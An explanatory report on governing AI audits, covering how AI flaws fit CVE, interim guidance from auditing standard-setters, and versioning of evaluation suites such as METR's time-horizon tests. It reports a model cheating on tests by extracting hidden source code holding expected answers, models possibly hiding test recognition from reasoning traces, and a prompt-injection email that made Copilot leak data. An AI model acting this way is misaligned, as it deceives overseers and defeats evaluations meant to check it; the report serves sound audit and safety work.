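An auditor can sensibly start by listing the system's tools, data and users, then use both Top 10 lists to check for forgotten risks. The auditor then chooses tests from the guide and adds new ones where it has none. References to list entries should include the year, because LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in 2025 and means misinformation in 2026. OWASP has made its links to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE, easier to maintain by moving them into one appendix that names the version of each.

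### Flaws without a version or a patch

Some AI flaws fit CVE well because they affect a named product and a company is responsible for it and can repair it. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email, follow the instructions and leak private data. Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers.

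Now suppose that a certain prompt persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. An editor who tried to write a CVE record for this would run into trouble with almost every field:

- **The product version.** The developer may change a hosted model without changing its name, so two people using "the same" model a week apart may get different results.
- **The flaw.** Nobody can point to a faulty line of code, and the prompt may work in only three attempts out of 20.
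- **The fix.** Training the model to refuse that prompt may leave a reworded version working, so the developer can't honestly state that the flaw is gone.
- **The owner.** The same prompt may work on models from several developers, and none of them is the obvious one to number it.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list covers security flaws, which an attacker can exploit to steal data, tamper with a system or stop it working. But an AI model can do serious harm without an attacker, for example by giving bad medical advice or deleting files its user wanted to keep. A list of AI flaws that excluded all such cases would miss much of what AI auditors look for, while one that accepted every bad answer from every chatbot would be useless for deciding what to repair.

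People have adapted parts of the scheme instead of replacing it. CWE now has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which classifies the weakness without needing a version or a patch. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System because the usual severity questions don't capture what an agent could do with its tools. Incident databases record harmful events, which is easier than defining a flaw but depends on someone noticing the harm. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form for flaws in general-purpose AI and a centre that would pass each report to all the developers it might affect. This would help with attack prompts that work on many models, though developers would have to agree to take part.

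An audit steward could combine these ideas in one record. The record would list the model's name, instructions and tools, along with the date, instead of a version number. It would replace "vulnerable" with a count, such as "3 of 20 attempts", and "patched" with the result of a later test on reworded prompts. If the original prompt then failed in all 20 attempts but a reworded one succeeded in two, the entry would stay open.

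## Issuing interim guidance before a standard is revised

A numbered notice can warn auditors within a day that a test may be faulty, but it doesn't tell them what to do while a panel decides whether to change the standard. Financial auditing has long had this problem because its standards are binding and each change must go through due process, such as public consultation and a board vote. Standard-setters therefore also publish quicker advice that explains existing requirements without adding new ones.

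Two of these bodies keep good records of how they issue interim guidance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries adopt. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States and inspects the auditors.

### How long a standard takes

In its *Framework for Activities*, written for its 2020–2023 strategy, the IAASB gives the usual time for each kind of work.

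| Route | Usual time | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| New or broadly revised standard | 2–4 years, or 3–5 years for a more significant project | Any requirement or principle |
| Narrow-scope amendment | 12–18 months for the standard-setting phase | A few requirements, but not the principles behind them |
| Non-authoritative guidance | No fixed time | Nothing; it explains requirements that already exist |

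A narrow amendment goes through the same due process as a full revision, so it is quicker mainly because there is less to settle. The IAASB uses narrow amendments when a change is too urgent to wait for a full revision and guidance would not be enough.

Large projects can take even longer than the table suggests. The Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB, traces the history of one on audit evidence (PIOB, 2026). The IAASB consulted the public on a draft in 2022, then paused the work to bring in technology and companies' internal controls. It approved a new proposal in December 2024. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), it approved three linked drafts in June 2026 and will take comments until 15 December. It expects to finish in 2027, about five years after the first consultation, and firms will then need time to adopt the new rules.

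Leaving a standard unrevised also causes problems. The IAASB's standard on reviewing companies' interim accounts has hardly changed since 2005. The PIOB reports that auditors apply it inconsistently and that there is a growing risk that countries will adopt their own standards. The IAASB published a draft revision in May 2026.

### From staff clearance to a board vote

Guidance doesn't go through due process, but it still needs approval. The IAASB has four approval "channels", each involving more people than the last.

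| Channel | Who prepares the text | Who has to agree | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff | The technical director and the board's chair or deputy chair, after a deputy director's review | Staff alerts, questions and answers, webinars |
| 2 | Staff or a working group, with input from at least two board members or technical advisers | As in channel 1; the head of any working group must also recommend publication | As in channel 1, plus working-group papers |
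| 3 | A working group, for guidance documents | As in channel 2, after every board member has had a chance to object | Guidance documents, and other material except practice notes |
| 4 | A working group, following a proposal that the board has approved | A simple majority of the full board | Practice notes, and anything else that needs this much scrutiny |

In channel 3, the IAASB treats a board member's silence as consent. This avoids a meeting, but the IAASB can't tell whether a silent member agrees or never opened the email. In channel 4, the board debates the issues in public and can choose to hold a public consultation.

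The technical director chooses the channel, and the chair or deputy chair has to agree. They consider how complex the subject is, how far the text interprets the standards, how much it is likely to change what auditors do, and whether it affects people outside the audit. They also consider the risk that guidance will tie auditors to one method. A short reminder of an existing rule can therefore go out through channel 1, while guidance on how to interpret a disputed rule needs more scrutiny, even if it is equally urgent.

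A standard-setter may also take some time to choose between issuing guidance and amending the standard. In September 2026 the IAASB discussed problems that auditors had reported with its standard on accounting estimates. Its project team's first recommendations included both new guidance and possible narrow amendments.

### Fifteen alerts in eleven years

The PCAOB's best-known interim guidance is its series of Staff Audit Practice Alerts. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* says the alerts highlight new or otherwise noteworthy circumstances that may affect how auditors work under existing requirements. They give the staff's views, which the board may not share, and they "are not rules, policies, or statements of the Board". Ignoring an alert is therefore not a violation in itself, though an auditor who does so may well violate the standard it explains.

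The PCAOB issued 15 alerts between 28 July 2006 and 5 October 2017, on average one every nine or ten months. The first was about stock options and followed a scandal over how companies dated them. A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. Some companies had secretly used the lower price from an earlier date, so the option was already worth something when it was granted. Under the accounting rules of the time, they should have recorded the difference between the two prices as pay, and many had not.

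*The Wall Street Journal* brought the practice to wide attention on 18 March 2006, and the alert appeared 132 days later. Specialists could see the problem earlier, because Erik Lie, a finance professor, had published statistical evidence of it in May 2005. Counted from that first good evidence, the delay was 14 months.

The PCAOB issued its alert on auditing in the financial crisis on 5 December 2008, 81 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Counting from the bankruptcy is also debatable, because credit markets had been in trouble since the summer of 2007. In December 2007, the PCAOB had already issued an alert on auditing the fair value of financial instruments, a problem that the crisis made worse.

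These delays mattered less for financial auditors than the dates suggest, because most companies publish audited accounts once a year. Many had already filed their 2005 accounts when the newspaper article appeared, so an alert in July was in time for the next round. The December 2008 alert also came just before most companies' year-end. AI audits, however, are not concentrated at one time of year. An auditor may have only a few days before a model's release, as SecureBio did with Astra, and several models could come out in 132 days.

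An alert can come out before a change takes effect if the change is scheduled. The last alert, in October 2017, covered revenue from contracts with customers, for which new accounting rules had been public since 2014. Most listed companies had to apply those rules from the start of 2018. An AI audit steward could also issue early alerts about changes it knows about in advance, such as a new law or a developer's announcement that it will stop showing auditors its models' reasoning traces.

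The PCAOB has continued to publish guidance since the last alert, but of a different kind. Its list includes 13 implementation documents dated from August 2018 to November 2023, nine of them from 2019. Most explain how to apply particular standards or rules, for example on accounting estimates and the use of specialists. PCAOB staff now publish most warnings about new risks in a separate series of reports called Spotlights. In an April 2020 Spotlight, they reminded auditors what to consider in audits that were nearly complete when COVID-19 struck.

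All 15 alerts are still on the PCAOB's website, and its list marks none as expired. Two, from 2008 and 2011, refer in their titles to "the current economic environment". Readers can tell from the dates that neither is about today's economy, but it's much harder to tell whether a 2012 alert on professional scepticism still reflects the staff's views.

### A public list of unsolved problems

A standard-setter can also help auditors by publishing the problems it knows about but hasn't yet solved. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) does this for technology in financial audits. Each entry describes an issue and records its priority, who raised it, what the board might do, and which standards the board might have to change.

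| Issue in the first edition | Possible action | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the term "automated tools and techniques" covers an ordinary spreadsheet | Change the standards | High |
| How an audit firm can check a tool when the seller keeps its design secret | Gather more information | High |
| Whether the standards should provide for continuous auditing, with reports in near-real time | Gather more information | Low |

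The second issue is most serious for small audit firms, which buy more of their tools from outside. The IAASB heard that some of these firms are reluctant to buy them because they fear questions from regulators. AI auditors have a similar difficulty with models whose developers give them little access.

A low priority means the IAASB is watching an issue but does not plan to act yet. Continuous auditing dates from the late 1980s and has had formal guidance since 1999, but the board wants to see whether it becomes common before rewriting standards that weren't designed for it. Auditors who look up the issue can at least see that the board knows about the gap.

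The IAASB published its technology catalogue in May 2025 and a second edition that November. In March 2026 the board approved a written process for adding issues and recording their status. The third edition followed the board's June meeting and added five topics, including crypto-assets and cybersecurity threats to the companies under audit, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. Anyone can suggest an issue. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog Issues and Possible Actions* commits the board to updating the catalogue at least twice a year, and more often if necessary.

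Issuing warnings about AI tests twice a year would be too slow, but a catalogue helps a steward decide what to work on next and prevents repeated investigations of the same complaint.

### The guides on AI tools

Several of the catalogue's high-priority issues concern how audit firms check the AI tools they use in their own work, for example to search a client's transactions for anomalies or compare figures across financial statements. The IAASB's standards already require firms to manage the quality of their technology, but they don't explain how to do so for a system that gives different answers to the same question.

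The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* records that the board started this work in June 2025 with a "working hypothesis" that the existing standards, with some extra support, could be enough. The board then held eight roundtables with 243 participants. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants found the standards sound but wanted practical help applying them, especially to tools that are opaque or change over time. Firms had introduced measures such as repeated testing and different levels of approval for different tools, but these varied widely.

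In December 2025 the IAASB chose to write guidance instead of revising the standards. In March 2026 it approved a plan for a series of guides. It decided that each guide would need the full board's approval under channel 4, to give the guides more credibility and authority. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Expert Group Terms of Reference* (2026) set up a group of volunteers that meets monthly for about three hours. The group comments on drafts and can help write them, but the staff lead the work and the board decides.

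The first guide came out on 11 November 2026. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* gives the following schedule for the others, subject to the board's approval.

| Guide | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic concepts, responsibilities and risk assessment | 11 November 2026 |
| 2 | What a firm should do before it allows a tool to be used | January or February 2027 |
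| 3 | Using and supervising a tool during an audit | April or May 2027 |
| 4 | Monitoring a tool and correcting problems, in a combined edition of all four guides | July or August 2027 |

Guidance produced this way may not be faster than changing a standard. The first guide appeared 11 months after the board chose this route, and the last should appear after 19 or 20 months. A narrow amendment normally takes 12 to 18 months from a comparable starting point. The comparison isn't exact, since four guides contain far more text than a typical amendment, and auditors often have to wait before an amendment takes effect. But it suggests that getting the full board's approval takes up much of the time saved by skipping due process.

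Publishing in stages recovers some of that time. Firms can use the first guide now, though the IAASB has warned that it may revise that guide as it writes the others. In September 2026 the board reduced the series to four guides and extended it from generative AI to all AI-enabled tools, without needing a new consultation. The disadvantage is that the guide on monitoring comes last, and a firm that already uses an AI tool probably needs that one most urgently.

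Other bodies were quicker. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) had published guidance on generative and agentic AI by April 2026. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* reports that the FRC's worked examples include using AI to summarise board minutes. India's audit regulator followed in July with a staff paper. Business Standard's *AI cannot replace auditor judgement, flags automation bias in audits* reports that the paper tells auditors to monitor a tool throughout its life and reapprove it when necessary. Bacudo's (2026) *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* reports that the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid in October.

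An international firm may therefore have to compare four sets of advice, although participants at the roundtables had asked the IAASB for global consistency. Each additional document makes it harder for the IAASB to establish common terms, even if the documents don't conflict. The British and Indian regulators, for instance, both hold the human auditor responsible whatever the tool does. The steward of an AI audit manual would probably do better to publish a two-page alert early and a full guide later.

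### Does guidance escape public scrutiny?

Before a new IAASB standard is final, the PIOB certifies that the IAASB followed due process and that the standard serves the public interest, but guidance doesn't need this certification. In April 2026 the PIOB raised concerns about the IAASB's growing use of guidance. The IAASB doesn't have to consult the public on guidance, auditors don't have to follow it, and it could replace standards where they are needed.

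The PIOB welcomed the speed of the IAASB's work on AI tools and did not ask it to stop. It acknowledged that the IAASB had kept it informed, had chosen board approval and was relying more on outside experts. But it wants the IAASB to remain accountable for what those experts contribute, and it suggested that the PIOB's own oversight might have to change to cover guidance.

The concern is strongest if auditors treat the guides as binding in practice. Four of the 17 members of the expert group come from audit or securities regulators, including the PCAOB. Roundtable participants also wanted regulators to interpret the standards more consistently. If inspectors start using the guides to judge whether a firm manages its tools properly, firms will follow them to avoid criticism. The guides would then work much like rules, although the public never had a formal chance to comment. If inspectors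 ignore the guides, firms can too, and the advice may not protect anyone.

In February 2026, two months before the PIOB published its concerns, the IAASB said it had chosen guidance because guidance is quicker to write, easier to update and easier to coordinate with other organisations, including the board that sets accountants' ethical standards. It also considered practical advice the most effective way to help firms apply the existing standards, since these are based on principles and don't depend on a particular technology.

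These are good reasons for issuing guidance first, but they don't settle whether the standards need to change later. The IAASB's conclusion matched the hypothesis it began with, and the people it consulted were not a balanced group. Seven members of the expert group work for large audit networks, and none represents investors. Only about five of the 243 roundtable participants seem to have been investors or other users of accounts. Audit firms know the most about the tools, but they stand to benefit from non-binding guidance.

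So far there's little sign that guidance has replaced standard-setting on technology as a whole. The IAASB's three draft standards on audit evidence also cover automated tools, and anyone can comment on them. The risk that guidance will replace standard-setting is greater for the quality-management standards, because the IAASB is publishing guides on them without revising the text. A fair test would be whether, after inspectors have checked a year or two of audits, firms are neglecting something that only a requirement could make them do.

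A compromise is also possible. The PIOB mentions limited consultation combined with specialist advice, and the IAASB has said it will explore an "enhanced" process for guidance on complex subjects. A steward could open a draft for comment for two or three weeks, which would give outsiders a chance to find mistakes without adding months.

### When temporary rules stay

Interim guidance can also last much longer than intended. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, and the new board needed auditing standards at once. In April 2003 it adopted the American Institute of CPAs' existing standards "on an interim basis", planning to review them and decide which to keep.

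Some of these standards were still in force 21 years later. They included the basic rules on an auditor's independence, training and due professional care. The PCAOB adopted their replacement, AS 1000, in May 2024, and it applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

Adopting the old standards in 2003 was sensible because the alternative was to have none. Many of their principles were sound, so leaving them in place probably did less harm than a hurried rewrite would have. But the standards had no expiry date, and nothing happened automatically if the PCAOB failed to review them, so it could always work on something more urgent. Old AI test procedures would be much more dangerous than an old rule on independence.

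Urgent standards can also contain temporary parts. The IAASB wrote its standard for checking companies' sustainability reports on an accelerated schedule and approved it in September 2024. To finish that year, it covered corporate groups with broad principles as an interim measure. It also required sustainability auditors to communicate with financial auditors, but not the reverse. In April 2026, the PIOB was still asking the IAASB to address both gaps. The gaps are on a public list, so critics can keep raising them.

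### A model alert for AI auditors

An AI audit alert can combine the PCAOB's short format with an expiry date and a planned route to a permanent rule. The example below, about reasoning traces, uses illustrative numbers, dates and procedures.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Alert 7, 1 December 2026 |
| Risk | An auditor may conclude that a model did not recognise a test because its reasoning trace doesn't mention one. Newer models may behave differently without giving a reason in the trace. |
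| Evidence | One experiment by Transluce, August 2026. Low certainty, because it did not measure how often auditors miss a model that is hiding its abilities. |
| Existing requirements | Recommendation 14 tells auditors to search reasoning traces. It remains in force, and this alert adds no requirement. |
| Suggested procedures | Run a sample of tasks twice, changing only who the user appears to be, and compare the answers. Check the logs of what the model did. If the trace is the only evidence, say so in the audit report. |
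| Status | Advice from staff, reviewed by two panel members. The full panel has not approved it. |
| Expiry date | 31 May 2027 |
| Route to a standard | Public consultation on Recommendation 14 in February and March 2027; panel decision by 30 April. |

The "existing requirements" part will often be the hardest to write, because AI auditing has very few binding standards, whereas a PCAOB alert can refer to many. If an alert concerned groups of cooperating agents and the manual had no rule about them, this part should read "none". The suggested procedures would then be the only advice available, and auditors would probably treat them as a rule, so the steward should have more people review such an alert than one that only explains an existing recommendation.

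A process like the IAASB's channel 2 seems right for most alerts. Staff would write the text, two panel members with no financial interest in the subject would review it, and the chair would approve it, all within ten working days. A full-panel vote would take longer, and the extra scrutiny is probably not worth the delay for advice that lasts only six months. MITRE's rapid-response reports on attacks, described earlier, serve a similar purpose, but an audit alert also has to relate its advice to auditors' existing requirements.

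METR also limited its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to six months. Before an alert expires, the steward should change the recommendation, withdraw the alert and publish the reason, or renew it once after a public consultation. This largely answers the PIOB's concern, because urgent advice issued without consultation would need one to stay in force for long.

An expiry date creates a new risk that a short-staffed steward will miss the deadline and auditors will lose advice that is still correct. The alert should therefore stay on the website after it expires, with a label such as "Expired 31 May 2027, no decision made". Auditors could still choose to follow it, and everyone could see that the steward was late.

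## Changing an evaluation suite without losing comparability

An alert can warn auditors that a test is faulty, but someone still has to repair it. Any change to an evaluation suite (a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules) can affect a model's score, as removing seven tasks did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The steward has to measure how much each change affects the scores, and auditors have to record enough detail for others to repeat their tests.

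### What to record

Version pinning means recording the exact version of everything that affects a result, which for a test of an AI model includes at least nine things.

| What to pin | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Adding ten easy tasks to a suite of 100 raises most models' scores. |
| Scoring rule | A program that works but breaks one of the task's rules can count as a success or a failure. |
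| Harness: the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and records its answers | One harness deletes the early part of a long task from the model's view, while another keeps a summary of it. |
| Tools | A model with web search can look up what another model has to work out. |
| Prompts | Telling a model to check its work may produce successes that a shorter instruction doesn't. |
| Token and time budget: how much text a model may process, and for how long | A run that ends too early counts as a failure, even if the model was about to finish. |
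| Number of attempts | A model that succeeds once in eight attempts scores 12.5% on average, but 100% if one success is enough. |
| Grading model, if one AI model marks another's answers | An updated grader may reject answers that the old one accepted. |
| Model under test | A developer can update a hosted model without renaming it, or give auditors a copy without the usual safeguards. |

These details can greatly affect scores. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on what is nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a well-known exam, and concluded that the evaluators had used different harnesses.

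An audit report has to state which harness and how many attempts produced each result it cites, because an evaluator's general description of its method is not enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR chooses a suitable harness for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks. The page describes six runs per task, but a March 2026 post (METR, 2026) gives eight as typical.

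### One model, three time horizons

METR has reported three different time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026 and about 4 hours 54 minutes after a correction in March.

The January figure came from a new version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which increased the total from 170 to 228. About 102 tasks stayed the same. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had faulty scoring. METR also replaced its harness, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source harness developed by the UK AI Security Institute.

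METR changed both the tasks and the harness, so comparing only the old and new scores would not have shown which change caused a difference. It therefore did an overlap run, testing the same models before and after a change, by running five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. The table shows three of them, with their results on version 1.1 in the last column.

| Time horizon in minutes | Old tasks, old harness | Old tasks, new harness | New tasks, new harness |
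|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

For Opus 4.5, the new harness lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50. Both effects are small compared with the 95% confidence interval on version 1.1, which runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation, and relatively little to the harness. But o3 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored significantly higher with the old harness, so the harness's effect depends on the model.

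The main benefit of version 1.1 is greater precision at the top of the range. It has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, compared with 14 before, and the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 1,268 minutes to 729. But METR has measured human completion times for only five of those 31 tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

An auditor could report the January result like this: "Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1 (95% interval 170–729). The figure on version 1.0 was 289 minutes. The suite changed in between, so the difference is not evidence that the model improved."

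The March correction concerned the calculation. METR estimates a model's chance of completing a task with this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. METR's software fits h and β to the results, but until 3 March 2026 it also penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve through those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

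Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected figures from METR's data file. The figure for Opus 4.5 fell to about 4.9 hours, close to its original value, and the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR had kept the results of the individual attempts, so it could recalculate these figures without retesting the models.

The suite is still called Time Horizon 1.1, however, so "Opus 4.5 on version 1.1" could mean either 320 minutes or about 294. An auditor should add the date of the calculation. If an earlier audit report used the old figure, the auditor should also publish the new one and say whether it changes a finding. For example, Opus 4.5 would have dropped below a 300-minute threshold.

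Other reasonable choices matter more than this mistake did. METR found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Doing better on short tasks can also lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve would start nearer 100% and could drop more steeply.

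The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Pinning can't fix this, because a second auditor using the same task times would repeat the error.

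### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
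|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success partly measures how well the model exploits a faulty test. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

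The choice of scoring rule could easily decide an audit. METR used a 20-hour threshold for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It did not apply that threshold to Sol, but Sol would have been below it under the standard rule and above it under the other two. The auditor should therefore commit to a scoring rule before testing, when nobody knows which rule would favour the developer.

An honest auditor would report all three figures, identify the standard rule and call the test inconclusive. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Auditors can use such evidence too, if they make clear that their conclusion doesn't come from the time-horizon test.

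Rewording the tasks might also reduce cheating. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact task instructions affect how often a model cheats. New instructions would change the suite, though, so the steward would have to retest older models with them before comparing results.

### Two harnesses, and a corrected set of problems

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text a model can take into account at once.

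The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score is a better measure of what Astra can do with its developer's own software. A safety auditor usually wants to know the most a system can do, so a capability threshold should apply to the higher score if users could get the same features. The report should name the harness beside each score.

FrontierMath is a test made up of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released version 2 to correct errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, had 50 problems at launch and has 43 in version 2.

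If a model had solved 20 of the original Tier 4 problems, and all 20 are in version 2, its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% without it solving any more problems. The errors could have a larger effect. If every error had caused the scorer to reject a correct answer, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old collection. The real effect was probably smaller, because some errors wouldn't change a mark.

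An auditor who has saved a model's answers can regrade them where only the official solution has changed. Where a problem's wording has changed, the model has to attempt it again. If neither is possible, the report should label the old score "version 1, not comparable with version 2".

### Releasing a new version

A version number is most useful if readers can tell from it what happened to the old results. A steward could use three levels.

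| Change | Example number | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected calculation, with the same tasks and attempts | 1.1 to 1.1.1 | Recalculate all of them |
| Tasks added, repaired or removed, or a new harness, while the suite still measures the same ability | 1.1 to 1.2 | Do an overlap run, then decide whether to convert them |
| New scoring rule or new kind of task | 1.2 to 2.0 | Start a new series and review every threshold |

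Under this scheme, METR's March correction would have had its own version number. METR's next update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), would probably count as version 2.0. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models design new evaluations, which METR's researchers score. For such tasks, an auditor also has to record who judged the work and what instructions the judges had.

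The change record should list every altered task and the reason for the change. METR's record for version 1.1 separates the 53 altered tasks into 27 with a new definition, 13 with a new estimate of how long humans take, and 13 with both. Most of METR's tasks are private, because developers could train models on published ones. A steward can still publish an identifier and the type of change for each private task without revealing the task's text.

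In the overlap run, the steward should change one thing at a time where possible. The models should range from weak to strong, with at least one on each side of every threshold. This is slow, since a full time-horizon evaluation of one model typically takes METR at least one to two weeks.

The steward then decides whether to convert the old results. It can recalculate them if only the formula changed, or if it removed tasks but kept the score for each task. New tasks are harder because the old models have never attempted them. A single conversion factor would not have worked for METR, because GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% on version 1.1, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

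Statistical methods can help when a new test run is impossible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many different tests on one scale. Linking tests this way requires enough models that have been run on more than one of them, and it works best within the range of those models' scores.

Conversion also assumes that equal steps mean the same thing all along a scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steward should not assume that a conversion worked out on short tasks also holds for long ones.

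The old version should stay runnable for at least as long as anyone can dispute an audit that used it. METR keeps the results of both versions on its website, along with its analysis code and data. Outsiders can use these to check the calculations, but they would also need the private tasks to repeat the tests.

### An overlap run that turns a pass into a fail

Suppose a suite contains 100 hacking tasks, and a model fails the audit if it completes 50% or more of them. The steward replaces or repairs 30 tasks, then tests five models on both versions of the suite with the same harness and budget.

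| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Audit result with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | Pass on both |
| B | 31% | 37% | Pass on both |
| C | 38% | 45% | Pass on both |
| D | 46% | 54% | Pass, then fail |
| E | 57% | 65% | Fail on both |

The steward starts with the 70 unchanged tasks. Model D completed 33 of them in the first run and 34 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 30 changed tasks, its successes rose from 13 to 20. These tasks account for seven of the eight additional successes, so the steward has to find out why Model D did better on them.

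If the old scoring program rejected correct solutions, version 1.1 underestimated the models. The threshold should then stay at 50%, and the auditor should tell the developer that the earlier pass was probably a mistake.

If the new tasks are simply easier, the steward should raise the threshold. Models D and E both gained eight points, so 50% on version 1.1 corresponds to about 58% on version 1.2. With the threshold raised to match, Model D passes again. Without Model E, the steward would have no result above the old threshold and would have to guess how scores in that range had changed.

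Some of the 30 tasks may have been repaired and others made easier, so the steward has to check each one. The people who do the checking should not know which developers the decision would affect.

Model D's original score was also too close to the threshold for a confident pass. If the tasks are a random sample of possible hacking tasks, the 95% interval around a score near 50% is about ten points either way. Both 46% and 54% are consistent with a true success rate of 50%, and the original report should have said so. The change between versions is easier to measure than either score, because the versions share most of their tasks.

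### What evaluators record now

In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST announced voluntary draft guidance on this kind of testing, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and tests, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft applies to automated tests, so it would be less help with tasks that people have to judge, such as the evaluation designs in METR's November update.

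A more detailed reporting format comes from Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed practitioners to decide what an evaluator should report at each stage:

- **Design:** what the test is meant to measure, and evidence that it does.
- **Before the run:** the protocol, scoring method and checks for contamination, meaning test questions or answers in a model's training data.
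- **During the run:** logs, settings and any differences between runs.
- **Maintenance:** who can get the data, and whether the test is still in use.
- **Publication:** the results, and what others need to repeat them.

The format also records which part of a test a score refers to. For example, it records "GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH" as an accuracy score on the advanced section of MATH-500, a particular version of the test. Evaluators can leave fields blank, which makes the format easier to adopt, but a record in this format doesn't guarantee that the result can be repeated.

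Most published results lack details needed to repeat the test. Ghosh and colleagues applied their format to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. The median test had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both published results, the developers reported 0.0% of the settings and the outside evaluators 16.6%.

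These figures describe what evaluators publish, and many probably keep better records privately. The 96.5% figure also does not distinguish results missing one setting from results with none recorded. Still, the gaps make it hard to explain why scores differ. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit in 51.9% of cases.

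The data behind this study came partly from Every Eval Ever, a shared database of test results. IBM Research reports that evaluators named the platform serving the model only 2% of the time and gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, less than 25% of the time. Nobody can delete or quietly overwrite a record in the database, and conflicting results stay visible side by side. An audit steward could adopt the same rule, since readers can trust a corrected score more easily when they can still see the original.

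Good records make tests repeatable. The database team reran some tests from a public leaderboard, and the results mostly matched the originals. Where they didn't, the team could trace the difference to faults in the procedure.

### When a model is no longer available

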